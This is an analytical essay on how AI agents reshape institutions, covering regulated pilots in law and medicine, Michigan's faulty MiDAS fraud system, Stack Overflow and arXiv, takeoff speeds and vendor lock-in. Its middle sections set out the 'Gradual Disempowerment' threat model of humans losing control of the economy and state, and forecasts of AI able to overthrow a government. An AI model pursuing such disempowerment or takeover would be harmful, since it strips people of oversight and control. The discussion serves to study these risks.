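Professions are harder for newcomers to enter because the law restricts who may do the work. In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which licenses law firms in England and Wales, authorised Garfield.Law, a firm whose software recovers unpaid debts through the small claims court. A supplier uploads an unpaid invoice, and the software drafts a reminder for £2. If the customer still doesn't pay, it drafts a £7.50 letter threatening legal action, and then the court papers. The service covers debts of up to £10,000, which are often too small to justify an ordinary solicitor's fees.

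The regulator approved the firm under its existing rules, with safeguards for the software. The client must approve each step, and the system may not propose case law, because language models sometimes invent precedents. Named solicitors are accountable for everything the software produces, and the firm must carry insurance, like any other firm. At the launch, Philip Young, the solicitor who co-founded the firm, was checking every output and planned to check only samples later.

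Here the court, its procedure and the licensing system all stay in place. But layering on one institution may cause drift in another. Small claims in England already took around a year to reach trial. If software makes it worthwhile to sue over £300, the courts could receive many more claims under the same rules and take longer over all of them.

Utah went further in January 2026, when it began a pilot that lets software from the start-up Doctronic renew some prescriptions without a doctor deciding each case. A person has already diagnosed the patient and written the original prescription. The software asks patients about their health and passes doubtful cases to a doctor. The pilot covers about 190 common medicines for long-term conditions and excludes opioid painkillers, drugs for attention disorders and injections. A 2024 state law allows Utah's AI office to relax particular rules for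 a company during a trial.

Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the software acts alone. Even if they find no serious mistakes, the true rate of serious mistakes could still be as high as about 1.2%, the standard 95% upper limit (roughly three divided by the number of cases checked). Unless reviews continue after the first 250, the trial can therefore rule out a careless system but not a fairly dangerous one.

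The two places also differ in who is accountable. A solicitor at Garfield who fails to supervise the software properly could lose the right to practise. In Utah, no individual doctor has approved most of the renewals, and Doctronic took out malpractice insurance covering the software, so a harmed patient would mainly seek compensation from the company. Insurance can compensate the patient, but the risk of losing a licence gives a professional a personal reason to check the software's work. Both services do narrow, repetitive work that regulators could define in advance, so they are poor evidence about AI that argues trials or diagnoses illnesses.

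### How Michigan converted a fraud rule

Public agencies can also delegate enforcement of their rules to software. Michigan law allowed the state's unemployment agency to recover benefits from people who had lied to obtain them and charge a penalty of four times the amount. In October 2013 the agency introduced MiDAS, a program that compared claimants' records with their employers' and treated many mismatches as fraud, often without staff reviewing the case. The agency later reviewed about 22,000 of these automated findings and concluded that 93% were wrong.

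The fraud rule had not changed, but the agency was now using it to take money from people whose records merely contained a discrepancy. In 2022 Michigan agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit over the program, called MiDAS. MiDAS was far cruder than a modern agent, and a better system would presumably have made fewer mistakes, but the agency would still have had to decide whether a person must look at a case before it imposed a penalty.

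*Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) compares six American welfare systems that use algorithms. The systems in Michigan and New York moved from supporting claimants towards controlling them, while those in California and Washington did not. The system in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, focused on control throughout. Neither the party in power nor the type of vendor explained these differences, though six cases are too few to rule out either explanation.

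### Stack Overflow and arXiv

Some institutions rely on unpaid contributors. Stack Overflow is a public website where programmers answer one another's questions and vote on the answers. At the site's peak in 2014, users posted more than 200,000 questions a month. The number had fallen to roughly 100,000 when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and it was below 4,000 in December 2025.

Part of the decline had other causes, since the number had halved before ChatGPT existed, and many newcomers complained that moderators closed their questions. In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) estimated ChatGPT's contribution by comparing Stack Overflow with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where it was less useful at the time. Within six months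 of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen 25% relative to the others.

Programmers left the site for something quicker, though nobody abolished it or its rules. This is displacement in Mahoney and Thelen's sense. The archive survives, and the company licenses it to AI developers, including OpenAI and Google. A firm's ledger grows with every payment, but few people now add to this archive. When a programmer solves a new problem with a chatbot, the solution usually stays in a private conversation, where other programmers cannot find or correct it.

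arXiv, an online archive where scientists post papers before journals have reviewed them, had the opposite problem. Its moderators check that a submission is recognisable research in the right field, but not that its results are correct. Mahoney and Thelen note that institutions rest on assumptions that people often leave unstated. Open submission worked partly because writing a paper took weeks or months, so authors limited themselves. As AI made papers quicker to write, the same rule let in far more of them. According to arXiv's *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), monthly submissions roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope".

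On October 1, 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, which it called a stopgap. That same month, the administrator of decomp.dev responded to a flood of AI-assisted work by closing the site instead of adding a rule. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that arXiv received 42,152 papers in October, a record at the time and 4.4% more than in September.

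The cap probably affects few people, since most scientists post fewer than two papers a month and any of a paper's authors can submit it. October is one day longer than September and usually a busy month, so a single month cannot show whether growth has slowed. A limit per person does little when the increase comes from many people each posting slightly more. arXiv could lower the limit, but it would then turn away productive scientists along with careless ones.

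### Institutions that no longer need people

In these cases somebody could still object, leave, sue or change a rule. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose that power without any AI system seizing it, while governments, companies and markets carried on in much their present form. Their argument has six steps:

1. People live within large systems, chiefly the economy, the state and culture, that broadly give them what they want. Nothing guarantees this.
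2. People keep these systems on course by deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and also because the systems cannot run without human work and thought.
3. If AI takes over that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems can move away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful results, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
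5. Trouble in one system spreads to others. For example, companies that grow rich by replacing workers can spend some of the money on influencing politics.
6. If all the systems move away from human interests together, people may become unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and in the worst case unable to feed themselves.

Kulveit and colleagues point out that about 60% of American national income has gone to labour for over a century, and that consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. People can buy things because others pay for their work. Similarly, a government that depends on taxing its citizens' work has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. If it could live on taxes from AI companies' profits, it would have less reason to listen to its citizens.

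Competition moves the process along. A firm that insists on human review of every decision may lose business to one that doesn't. Payroll taxes and employment law apply when a firm hires a person but not when it runs an extra copy of an agent. Young people may stop training for work they expect AI to take, and the resulting shortage would give firms another reason to use AI. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a mild outcome, in which people live comfortably on investments or state payments but decide little, from a severe one, in which AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

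Most of this is what scholars of institutional change call drift. Some institutions have kept their form after losing their power. Mahoney and Thelen describe how the Labour Party wanted to abolish the British House of Lords, but the House survived through successive reforms that cut its powers and changed its membership. Parliaments similarly reduced European monarchs to ceremonial roles, and in Britain a bill still needs the king's formal assent to become law. In those cases power passed to elected politicians, but Kulveit and colleagues are concerned that with AI it could pass to no one.

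Kulveit and colleagues argue that methods for making each AI system follow its designer's intentions are not enough to keep people in charge. They are responding to the common objection that people who own agents remain in charge because agents do what their owners tell them. Even if every insurer had an agent that perfectly obeyed its board, each board might still cut human review because its rivals had, though all of them might prefer that none had. Boards could lose control together in this way, but that depends on competition being strong enough that no board can afford to refuse. Regulators already limit competition of this kind, as they did when they required solicitors to answer for Garfield's output.

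Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that accounts of this kind leave out resistance. Jedlička argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes matters worse but none that corrects them, so in their account society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. A rumour that a bank is failing can cause a run that ruins a sound bank, and fear of AI could likewise produce strikes, bans or new political parties long before AI had taken over much work. Jedlička calls such a break in social life, caused by expecting very advanced AI, a "social singularity".

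This criticism is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate. They answer that pressure in one system weakens defences in another. Voters might want the state to protect jobs, but by then companies would have more money to spend on persuading them otherwise. Jedlička is right that the outcome is less certain than the six steps suggest. arXiv noticed its problem and responded, and Michigan paid compensation, but both responses came late, and arXiv's has not yet reduced the flow of papers. The rumour about the bank shows that people's reactions can cause a disaster instead of preventing one.

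Others are more hopeful about deliberate reform. In *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* (2026), Weyl, Evans and White call for "reverse alignment", meaning large investments in redesigning institutions so that societies can use AI safely. They point to the Progressive Era, when American reformers responded to the power of industrial trusts with antitrust enforcement, regulatory agencies, labour unions and a professional civil service. India's digital identity and payment systems brought hundreds of millions of people into banking within years, though failures in the identity checks also denied some of the poorest people food rations and pensions.

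The Progressive Era is a weaker precedent if Kulveit and colleagues are right about the second step. Unions could win concessions because factories stopped when workers walked out, but a strike would not stop a company run by agents. Reformers would have to act while employers and governments still need people. Kulveit and colleagues offer some proposals but admit that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for preventing the whole process.

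Their argument can be partly checked against economic data. If labour's share of American income fell far below 60% and stayed there, while elections, courts and companies carried on as before, the third step would be under way. Kim and Koning's smaller start-ups are not yet evidence of that, since total employment at start-ups had not fallen in the research UNC Kenan-Flagler reported. Even a large fall in labour's share would not show whether voters had lost their influence over the state, which is harder to measure.

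## What each pattern implies for the speed of AI takeoff

Takeoff can refer to two different events. In a *capability takeoff*, AI systems quickly go from being useful at some work to being better than people at nearly all of it. In an *economic takeoff*, AI quickly changes how much the world produces and who does the work. The first could happen without the second. For example, a laboratory could build an AI that is better than any human accountant while every firm's invoices still waited for a manager's weekly approval.

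### One slow step holds back a fast agent

Suppose a firm takes 100 hours to pay an invoice. The clerks' work and the queue for it take 80 hours, the wait for a manager takes 15 and the bank takes 5. An agent working through the old accounting system does the clerks' part 50 times faster, in 1.6 hours. The other 20 hours don't change, so the firm pays in 21.6 hours, about 4.6 times as fast.

Computer scientists call the general rule Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that several processors can share:

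S = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Here *p* is the share of the original time that the new technology speeds up, *s* is how many times faster that share becomes, and *S* is the speed-up of the whole process. In the invoice example *p* is 0.80 and *s* is 50.

| Speed-up of the automated share (*s*) | Whole process, *p* = 0.80 | Whole process, *p* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.6 | 6.9 |
| 50 times | 4.6 | 14.5 |
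| 500 times | 5.0 | 19.3 |
| No time at all | 5 | 20 |

Making the agent ten times faster, from 50 to 500, barely helps a firm that keeps the manager's approval. Keeping the agent at 50 and speeding up the approval raises *p* to 0.95 and roughly triples the gain. A firm that layers agents on its old process therefore soon reaches a limit set by that process, and better models help little until the firm removes or redesigns the slow step.

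The formula measures how long one invoice takes, not what it costs to process, and a firm may care more about the clerks' wages than about paying suppliers sooner. It also assumes that the steps happen one after another. If the manager approved the purchase when the firm placed the order, the 15-hour wait would disappear and a manager would still have checked the purchase.

### The drop-in remote worker

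In June 2024 the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner gave an influential account, in *Situational Awareness*, of why slow adoption might end suddenly. A *Summary of Situational Awareness* on the Effective Altruism Forum gives his forecast as a further thousandfold to millionfold rise in effective computing power within about four years, enough to take models from the level of a smart high-school student to that of an expert worker. Meanwhile, in his account, firms had to do a lot of awkward custom work to connect models to their files and software, and by the time they finished, a better model would be out.

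Aschenbrenner expected this to change with the "drop-in remote worker", an AI that could join a firm the way a new remote employee does. It would get a login, read the handbook, learn the existing programs and ask colleagues questions, so the firm would need no custom work. The gains that clumsy integration had held back would then arrive together, and the economic effects could jump.

This is layering without the installation cost, so adoption could be abrupt, with thousands of firms hiring such AI workers in the same year. Each firm would still face the limit in the table above. Much larger gains would need AI to replace managers as well as clerks, and a firm's auditor or the law may require a human manager.

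More than two years later, the drop-in worker has partly arrived. Agents can use ordinary screen interfaces and do well on carefully specified tasks. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) describes a test of professional tasks that take people about seven hours on average. Expert judges rated a March 2026 model's work as good as or better than a professional's 83% of the time. In another test, of freelance projects that take a person several days, the best system at the time completed 4.17% to a professional standard. Both scores have probably risen since, but a firm hiring a drop-in worker would want it to do the second kind of work as well. In November 2026, Dwarkesh Patel still said that GPT-6 could solve famous mathematical problems but could not do a video editor's job (*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, 2026).

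### Whose adoption matters

David Manheim, an AI risk researcher, objected in 2024 that Aschenbrenner underestimated how slowly most of the economy would adopt such workers. He expected waves of bankruptcies among firms that adapted too late, and some delay while their assets changed hands. Power would concentrate in the firms that adapted in time.

The reply was that most firms' adoption hardly matters, because if AI laboratories use drop-in workers for their own research, AI improves faster whether or not the local grocery store ever cuts its costs. Manheim largely accepted this, saying that slow adoption would not change how fast AI improved but would delay when the rest of the world noticed.

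*Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else*, an online essay, argues that jobs outside AI research could be automated quickly once labs turn to them, because labs have put much less effort into those jobs and easy gains may remain. Every serious competitor is already trying to automate AI research, so any remaining delay there reflects real difficulty. Rapid automation is plausible where the obstacle is that nobody has trained a model for the job. It is less plausible in accounts departments, where much of the delay comes from managers, auditors and banks.

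Labs are also unusually well placed to adopt AI agents, as the AI Futures Project pointed out, and no outside auditor has to approve changes to how they run experiments.

### How far the labs have gone

Anthropic published an estimate of its own AI adoption in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes the method. Anthropic took about 15,000 research and development tasks from July's work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories of varying detail. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude graded each kind on a scale from no AI involvement to AI working alone.

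By August Claude led about 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February. Leading means roughly that Claude did most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervised. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work and did none of it entirely alone. The exact percentages deserve some caution because Claude graded its own maker's use of it, but the rise is too large for lenient grading alone to explain.

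Coding has changed in a similar way. In June 2026 The Decoder reported that Claude was writing over 90% of Anthropic's code. Anthropic also said that its average contributor merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter as in 2021–2024. According to Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the top tenth of OpenAI's researchers by AI use went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day in early summer to over $7,000 by the end of August.

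None of this measures how much faster the models themselves improve. If the 26% of work that Claude led took 26% of the time, and Claude did it 50 times faster, the formula gives a total speed-up of only 1.34. The total could be much higher only if the work that people and Claude do together also sped up.

The best outside evidence that it has comes from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks until late October, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data. They used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as over the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9,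 and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it within the next year. The benchmarks mostly contain tasks with clear answers. Outsiders also have to take much of the reasoning on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative so that other developers would not see it (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

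The evidence is still far better than in January 2026, when Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology judged in *When AI Builds AI* that the public evidence could not support forecasts of automated AI research. Most likely, the labs have adopted their own models very quickly and capability is rising faster as a result. The reply to Manheim has so far held up.

### The slow step inside a lab

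AI labs have bottlenecks too. The Decoder reported that human code review had become the new bottleneck at Anthropic by June 2026, an example of Amdahl's law. Anthropic merged eight times as much code while improving its models about twice as fast, which also suggests a bottleneck, although some of the extra code is probably of little value.

A lab can give review to AI, but it cannot do the same with chips. Researchers have to test their ideas by training models, and the number of chips limits how many experiments they can run. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster research labour must have become for progress to double despite this limit. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its assessment. The argument has three stages:

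1. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it, multiplied by how well the algorithms use that power. Suppose effective computing power used to double twice a year, once from more chips and once from better algorithms. To reach four doublings with the same growth in chips, the algorithms must supply three, so they must improve three times as fast. Cotra's own range for this step is two to three times.
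2. Better algorithms need both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, and the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of labour times computing power, then tripling the rate through labour alone takes nine times the labour. Doubling it takes four times.
3. Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and faster research uses them up sooner. That pushes the requirement today to perhaps ten times.

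Ten times the labour here means that each researcher does ten days' work in one day. Cotra thinks this is worth more than having ten times as many staff. Anthropic employees informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

Other estimates differ on how much faster labour must become to double overall progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses five times, and estimates that the AI Futures Project's model implies about eight. Anthropic had earlier suggested roughly ten times the fourfold gain it was then seeing, or about 40 times, which the Redwood analysis finds far too high. The lower the true requirement, the closer any lab is to a faster takeoff.

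The choice of formula matters even more. Under Amdahl's law, if experiments take half the time and labour the other half, research can never go more than twice as fast, however good the AI researchers are. Cotra's square-root rule has no ceiling. A hundredfold rise in labour makes discovery ten times faster, because researchers with more time to think choose better experiments and waste fewer chips. A doubling of progress fits either rule, but another doubling in 2027 without many more chips would be hard to explain if the ceiling were near two.

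### What forecasters expect now

Past forecasts show the gap between the two takeoffs. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions against 18 months of results. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on world events, underestimated AI most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had forecast that AI would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, which was more bullish than most forecasts, but it reached 94% by September.

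Most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, although some studies find that young people in the most exposed jobs are doing worse. AI spread a little faster than expected, assisting with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, when most had predicted 4%. If those tasks took 5.7% of working time, finishing them instantly would raise output by only about 6%. At the 12% that Todd forecast for 2027, output would rise by at most about 14%. These estimates leave out new things AI makes possible, such as a new drug.

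Patel's change of mind in November depended on treating AI research as a special case. Earlier in the year, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and to at least match the best experts in every field by 2030. Fast progress in mathematics was a large part of the reason. AI is best at problems whose answers it can check, and a lab can test a new training method by running it. Mathematicians also want new concepts, which are harder to check, whereas labs mostly want methods that work.

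Cindy Wu objected that somebody first has to define a measure that models cannot game, and that this is most of the difficulty. Patel answered that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game.

Patel also thinks that today's AI is worse than people at almost everything, and that well-defined coding tasks are a small part of an IT sector that makes up about 1% of the economy. This is consistent with expecting superintelligence soon if AI needs to be good only at AI research, because the improvements it finds there carry over to everything else.

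Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that AI research can run away on a fixed stock of chips. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he put the chance of such a runaway over the next three years at 10% to 20% and gave 2040 as his median date for full automation. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put the chance above 50% and thought it slightly more likely than not that AI would fully automate AI research in 2027. Paul Christiano, who leads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, estimated a one-in-three chance that, on the current path, AI able to overthrow a government would exist within a year (*Paul Christiano*, Patel, 2026).

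If Erdil is right that progress needs many more chips, slow adoption of AI by businesses such as grocery stores would slow takeoff slightly. Labs buy chips with money from customers and from investors who expect more customers, so slow adoption would eventually mean slower growth in computing power. Money has not been the limit so far. By Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion in annualised revenue by July, while superforecasters had expected $90 billion by the end of the year.

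### Speed under each pattern

| | Capability takeoff | Economic takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Layering | Slowed while people review the AI's work, as at Anthropic in June 2026 | Slow; old steps cap the gain at each firm, often at a few times the old speed |
| Displacement from above | Fast if AI takes over review and the choice of experiments; chips then set the pace | Uneven; each firm's gain jumps when it finishes replacing its old process, which can take years |
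| Bypass | Little effect, since a new lab needs the same chips | Slow at first, then fast in markets that newcomers can enter easily |

Most established firms are layering agents onto their existing software and processes, so the economic takeoff should begin slowly even if models improve much faster. Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate of decades is reasonable for a firm that never redesigns its process, but too long for one that does so early. Drop-in workers would make the gains start sooner but wouldn't raise their upper limit.

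Bypass is the most likely source of abrupt change. Suppose AI-built newcomers hold 1% of a market and double their share every year. After three years they have 8% and barely show up in national statistics. After six they have 64%, and established firms have lost most of that share in the last two years. Doubling every year is an assumption, and licences, customers' caution and established firms' reactions would all slow it. But the pattern matches the bankruptcies Manheim expected, and it would surprise anyone who had judged AI by how slowly established firms adopted it.

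A capability takeoff could also shorten the economic takeoff. Very capable AI could reduce the costs of *co-invention* by planning a firm's reorganisation, running the trial of a new ledger and drafting the case for the regulator, though someone with authority would still have to approve the changes.

Until then, AI can improve quickly without much effect on the economy. In the year to October 2026, on METR's estimate, Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast as before, largely because of AI, while GDP and employment showed no large effect. Manheim worried about this interval, when people who judge AI by its effect on their own work have little reason to think anything unusual is happening.

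## What each pattern implies for lock-in

Models improve so quickly that the agent a firm chooses this year will probably not be the best one next year. That matters much less if the firm can switch cheaply. Lock-in can form around the old accounting system, the agent's supplier, or the standard that connects the agent to the accounting system.

### The keyboard argument

David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, asked why keyboards still use the letter order that the inventor Christopher Sholes and the arms maker Remington had settled on by 1873. Sholes had rearranged the keys to keep the metal letter arms from jamming. By the 1890s, better machines had made this unnecessary. Some rival makers sold a layout whose main row held ten letters that could spell over 70% of English words, but between 1895 and 1905 they began offering QWERTY too.

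David attributed this to touch typing, which typists first learned on Remington's machines. Employers wanted the keyboard that most typists knew, and learners wanted the keyboard that most employers owned, so a small early lead kept growing. Makers could rearrange their keys cheaply, but typists could not easily retrain, so makers adopted the layout typists already knew. David concluded that the industry had settled too early on the wrong layout. The evidence for a better one was a 1940s US Navy experiment, in which retraining typists on August Dvorak's keyboard paid for itself within ten days.

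Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was worse than Dvorak's keyboard. Dvorak, who owned the patent, reportedly ran the Navy study that favored his design, and its scoring method cut the QWERTY group's measured improvement by almost half (Liebowitz and Margolis, *Typing Errors*, Reason, 1996). In a more careful government test in the 1950s, ten typists needed well over 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to regain their old speeds on Dvorak's keyboard. After that they improved more slowly than ten similar typists who got extra practice on QWERTY.

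Liebowitz and Margolis also doubted that employers would ignore an investment that, on the Navy's figures, returned about 2,200% a year. David had argued that employers were reluctant to pay for retraining because a typist could take the new skill to another employer. But if retraining paid for itself in ten days, an employer would recover the cost from any typist who stayed that long.

In *Coordination and Lock-In*, Farrell and Klemperer (2006) considered new typists, who have nothing to unlearn. If QWERTY is 5% slower than an alternative and they type for a fifth of their working time, choosing it loses them about 1% of their earnings, so using the same keyboard as everyone else must be worth at least that much to them. The estimate fails if QWERTY is not slower, and Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, found that it and its foreign variants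 suited their users well. The keyboard is therefore poor evidence that markets get stuck with much worse products, though David's account of how an early lead grows could still be right.

### When leaving pays

Farrell and Klemperer distinguish *switching costs*, which a customer incurs by changing supplier, from *network effects*, which make a product more valuable to each user as others adopt it. A firm mainly faces switching costs when it replaces its ledger, while network effects matter more when it chooses a protocol.

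A user should switch when

yearly gain × years of use > cost of moving

Suppose a firm pays $120,000 a year for its accounting system, and an equally good rival would cost $80,000. Over the five years it expects to use the new system, the firm would save 5 × $40,000 = $200,000. If moving costs $250,000, it should stay. If agents halve the cost of moving to $125,000, it should leave. *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* gives a stricter version of the rule, which discounts later savings because money next year is worth less than money now. At 8% a year, the savings are worth about $160,000, so the firm should still leave.

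The current vendor can do this calculation too. In Farrell and Klemperer's simplest model, a seller who already has the customer can charge a rival's price plus the cost of switching. Spread over five years, a $250,000 move adds $50,000 a year to the rival's price, so the vendor could charge up to $130,000 without losing the firm. With a $125,000 move, the limit falls to $105,000, and a vendor charging more would have to cut its price. Agents that make switching easier would therefore benefit even customers who stay, and would reduce the vendor's revenue even if it kept every database.

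Sellers know that a customer will be worth more later, so they compete for new customers with low introductory prices. In the simplest model, the early discount exactly offsets the later premium. Farrell and Klemperer think that in practice switching costs are more likely to raise prices overall.

### The old system of record

Layering agents on existing software weakens one source of lock-in, because agents need little retraining to use a new system, unlike the typists in Paul David's account of the QWERTY keyboard. The firm still has to move its records and rules.

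But agents also shrink the gain from leaving. If clerks waste $30,000 worth of time a year on clumsy screens, an agent that handles the screens reduces the yearly gain from switching by that amount. A firm could therefore find its old system easier to leave but have less reason to do so.

Shane Greenstein's study of American federal agencies that bought mainframes in the 1970s, cited by Farrell and Klemperer, found that agencies tended to return to a vendor they already used, even after he controlled for other influences on the choice. When companies later moved to servers, those that depended on their mainframe maker's software started later but did not finish later. This kind of lock-in seems to help a vendor win the next order more than it helps prevent a change of technology.

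### The company that supplies the agent

The notes an agent builds up about a firm's suppliers tie the firm to the agent's maker. The firm will also have written instructions for the agent and connected it to other programs, and staff will have learned which of its drafts need a close look. As a result, another maker's agent will be worse on its first day, even if the model behind it is better.

Written instructions are easy to copy, but another model may apply them differently. A firm that told its agent to "flag unusual payments" would have to find out which payments a new agent flags, probably by running both on the same invoices for a while. Notes in the supplier's own format may be harder to move, and the supplier has little reason to help.

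Figures on how often firms change model providers are scarce. Some of the best evidence comes from the food-delivery company DoorDash, which two US House committees questioned about its use of Chinese models. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the company had deployed 25 families of Chinese models at a cost of at least $5,000 each in computing and serving. DoorDash estimated that replacing a model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch most other uses to different models almost immediately.

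DoorDash also uses several providers at once. 杨 (2026), in *因使用中国Kimi写代码，美国最大外卖平台 DoorDash 被调查*, reports that it sends lower-level tasks to Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. DoorDash co-founder Andy Fang said in July that Kimi and Anthropic's Fable 5 together had beaten a pair of Anthropic models in internal tests, at lower cost. Using several suppliers, which Farrell and Klemperer call *multi-homing*, weakens lock-in because the firm already has an alternative running.

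DoorDash had an incentive to tell Congress that the models were easy to remove. It also has many engineers, and its estimates are for replacing models, which doesn't necessarily require moving years of an agent's notes. A forty-person firm that buys a finished invoice agent would probably find it harder to switch.

| | Lock-in to the old system | Lock-in to the agent's supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Layering | Continues, though leaving gets cheaper | Moderate, because the records and most rules are elsewhere |
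| Displacement from above | Ends when the firm retires the system | High if the supplier holds the rules and the agent's notes |
| Bypass | Never forms | Low at first, then grows as the notes and instructions pile up |

Agents therefore probably make it easier to leave old systems but harder to leave the agent's supplier. A firm has more control over the new dependence than it had over the old one, because it can keep its instructions, approval rules and the agent's notes in its own database and use the supplier only for the model. That takes more work at the start, when an introductory price makes the supplier's complete package look like the better deal.

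### The shared protocol

MCP, the protocol that connects agents to tools, becomes more useful to agent makers as more systems support it, and more useful to those systems as more agents support it. Because of this network effect, a company that owned the standard could use its position much as a vendor does with locked-in customers. On December 9, 2025, Anthropic gave MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation set up with contributions from Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block (Linux Foundation, 2025). By then, according to the project's own blog, developers were downloading MCP's software kits more than 97 million times a month, and ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot supported it (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

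The move makes it much harder for Anthropic to change MCP in ways that favour its own agents. However, The Stack reports that eight companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, each paid $350,000 for "influence over the strategic direction, budget, and approval of new technical projects." The largest suppliers of agents can watch one another in the foundation, but small software vendors and firms that only use agents have less say. The Agentic AI Foundation has since announced 97 new members, which may broaden the interests it represents.

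A neutral owner does not prevent the problem David described, in which everyone stays with a poor design because everyone else does. Backward compatibility may make switching easier. Farrell and Klemperer recount that the United States first adopted a form of colour broadcasting that existing black-and-white sets could not show, then replaced it with one that they could, so viewers no longer had to buy new sets at the same time. New versions of MCP could likewise keep working with old servers.

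MCP covers the connections between an agent and its tools. A firm that changes agents can keep its link to the accounting system, but MCP does not move the old agent's notes. InfoQ's *OpenAI and Anthropic Donate AGENTS.md and Model Context Protocol* (2025) reports that OpenAI gave the foundation AGENTS.md, a common format for the instructions that programmers write for coding agents. This also makes switching easier. Suppliers could agree on a similar format for an agent's notes, although each would make it easier for rivals to win its customers. Farrell and Klemperer think that sellers, especially dominant ones, choose incompatible products too often, and they favour careful government policy to encourage compatibility.

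### Lock-in as a security risk

On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of the two House committees published the results of their inquiry into Chinese open-weight models, which companies can download and run themselves. Besides DoorDash, they examined Airbnb and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor. In the report's foreword (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), the chairs compare the models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Another House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) summarises the chairs' warning that removing the models would also take several years and cost taxpayers billions.

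The companies' evidence suggests a shorter time for any one user. The foreword itself estimates that replacing a model takes months, and DoorDash's longest estimate was six months. Years are more plausible for the whole economy, because nobody knows where all the models are. A company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product that other companies buy. Anysphere sold its Composer 2 model under its own name, and the public learned that it was built on a Moonshot model only when an outside developer identified it. The chairs want an "AI bill of materials" that would list the models in a product for its buyers.

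It is doubtful that this is lock-in, which means staying with a system when a better one is available. The chairs concede that no American open-weight model offers the same mix of price, performance and flexibility, and the highest-ranked one came tenth in a ranking they reviewed, behind six Chinese models. These companies may well be worse off each year if they switched. The chairs worry that the companies' savings create a security risk for other people, which is a reason for regulation even if every company could switch immediately.

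The chairs also say Chinese developers sell at a loss with state support, and expect them to raise prices once customers depend on them. Some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. But IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) points out that a company can keep using a model it has downloaded even if the developer changes the terms for later versions. Airbnb runs its adapted Chinese models on servers in the United States and has paid the developer nothing. A provider that runs a model on its own servers can raise the price or withdraw the model, so on price alone a hosted American model carries more risk of lock-in than a downloaded Chinese one.

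Anysphere told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk. *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that SpaceX bought Cursor in August and that the two have since worked together on the Grok models, so Anysphere has a ready alternative.

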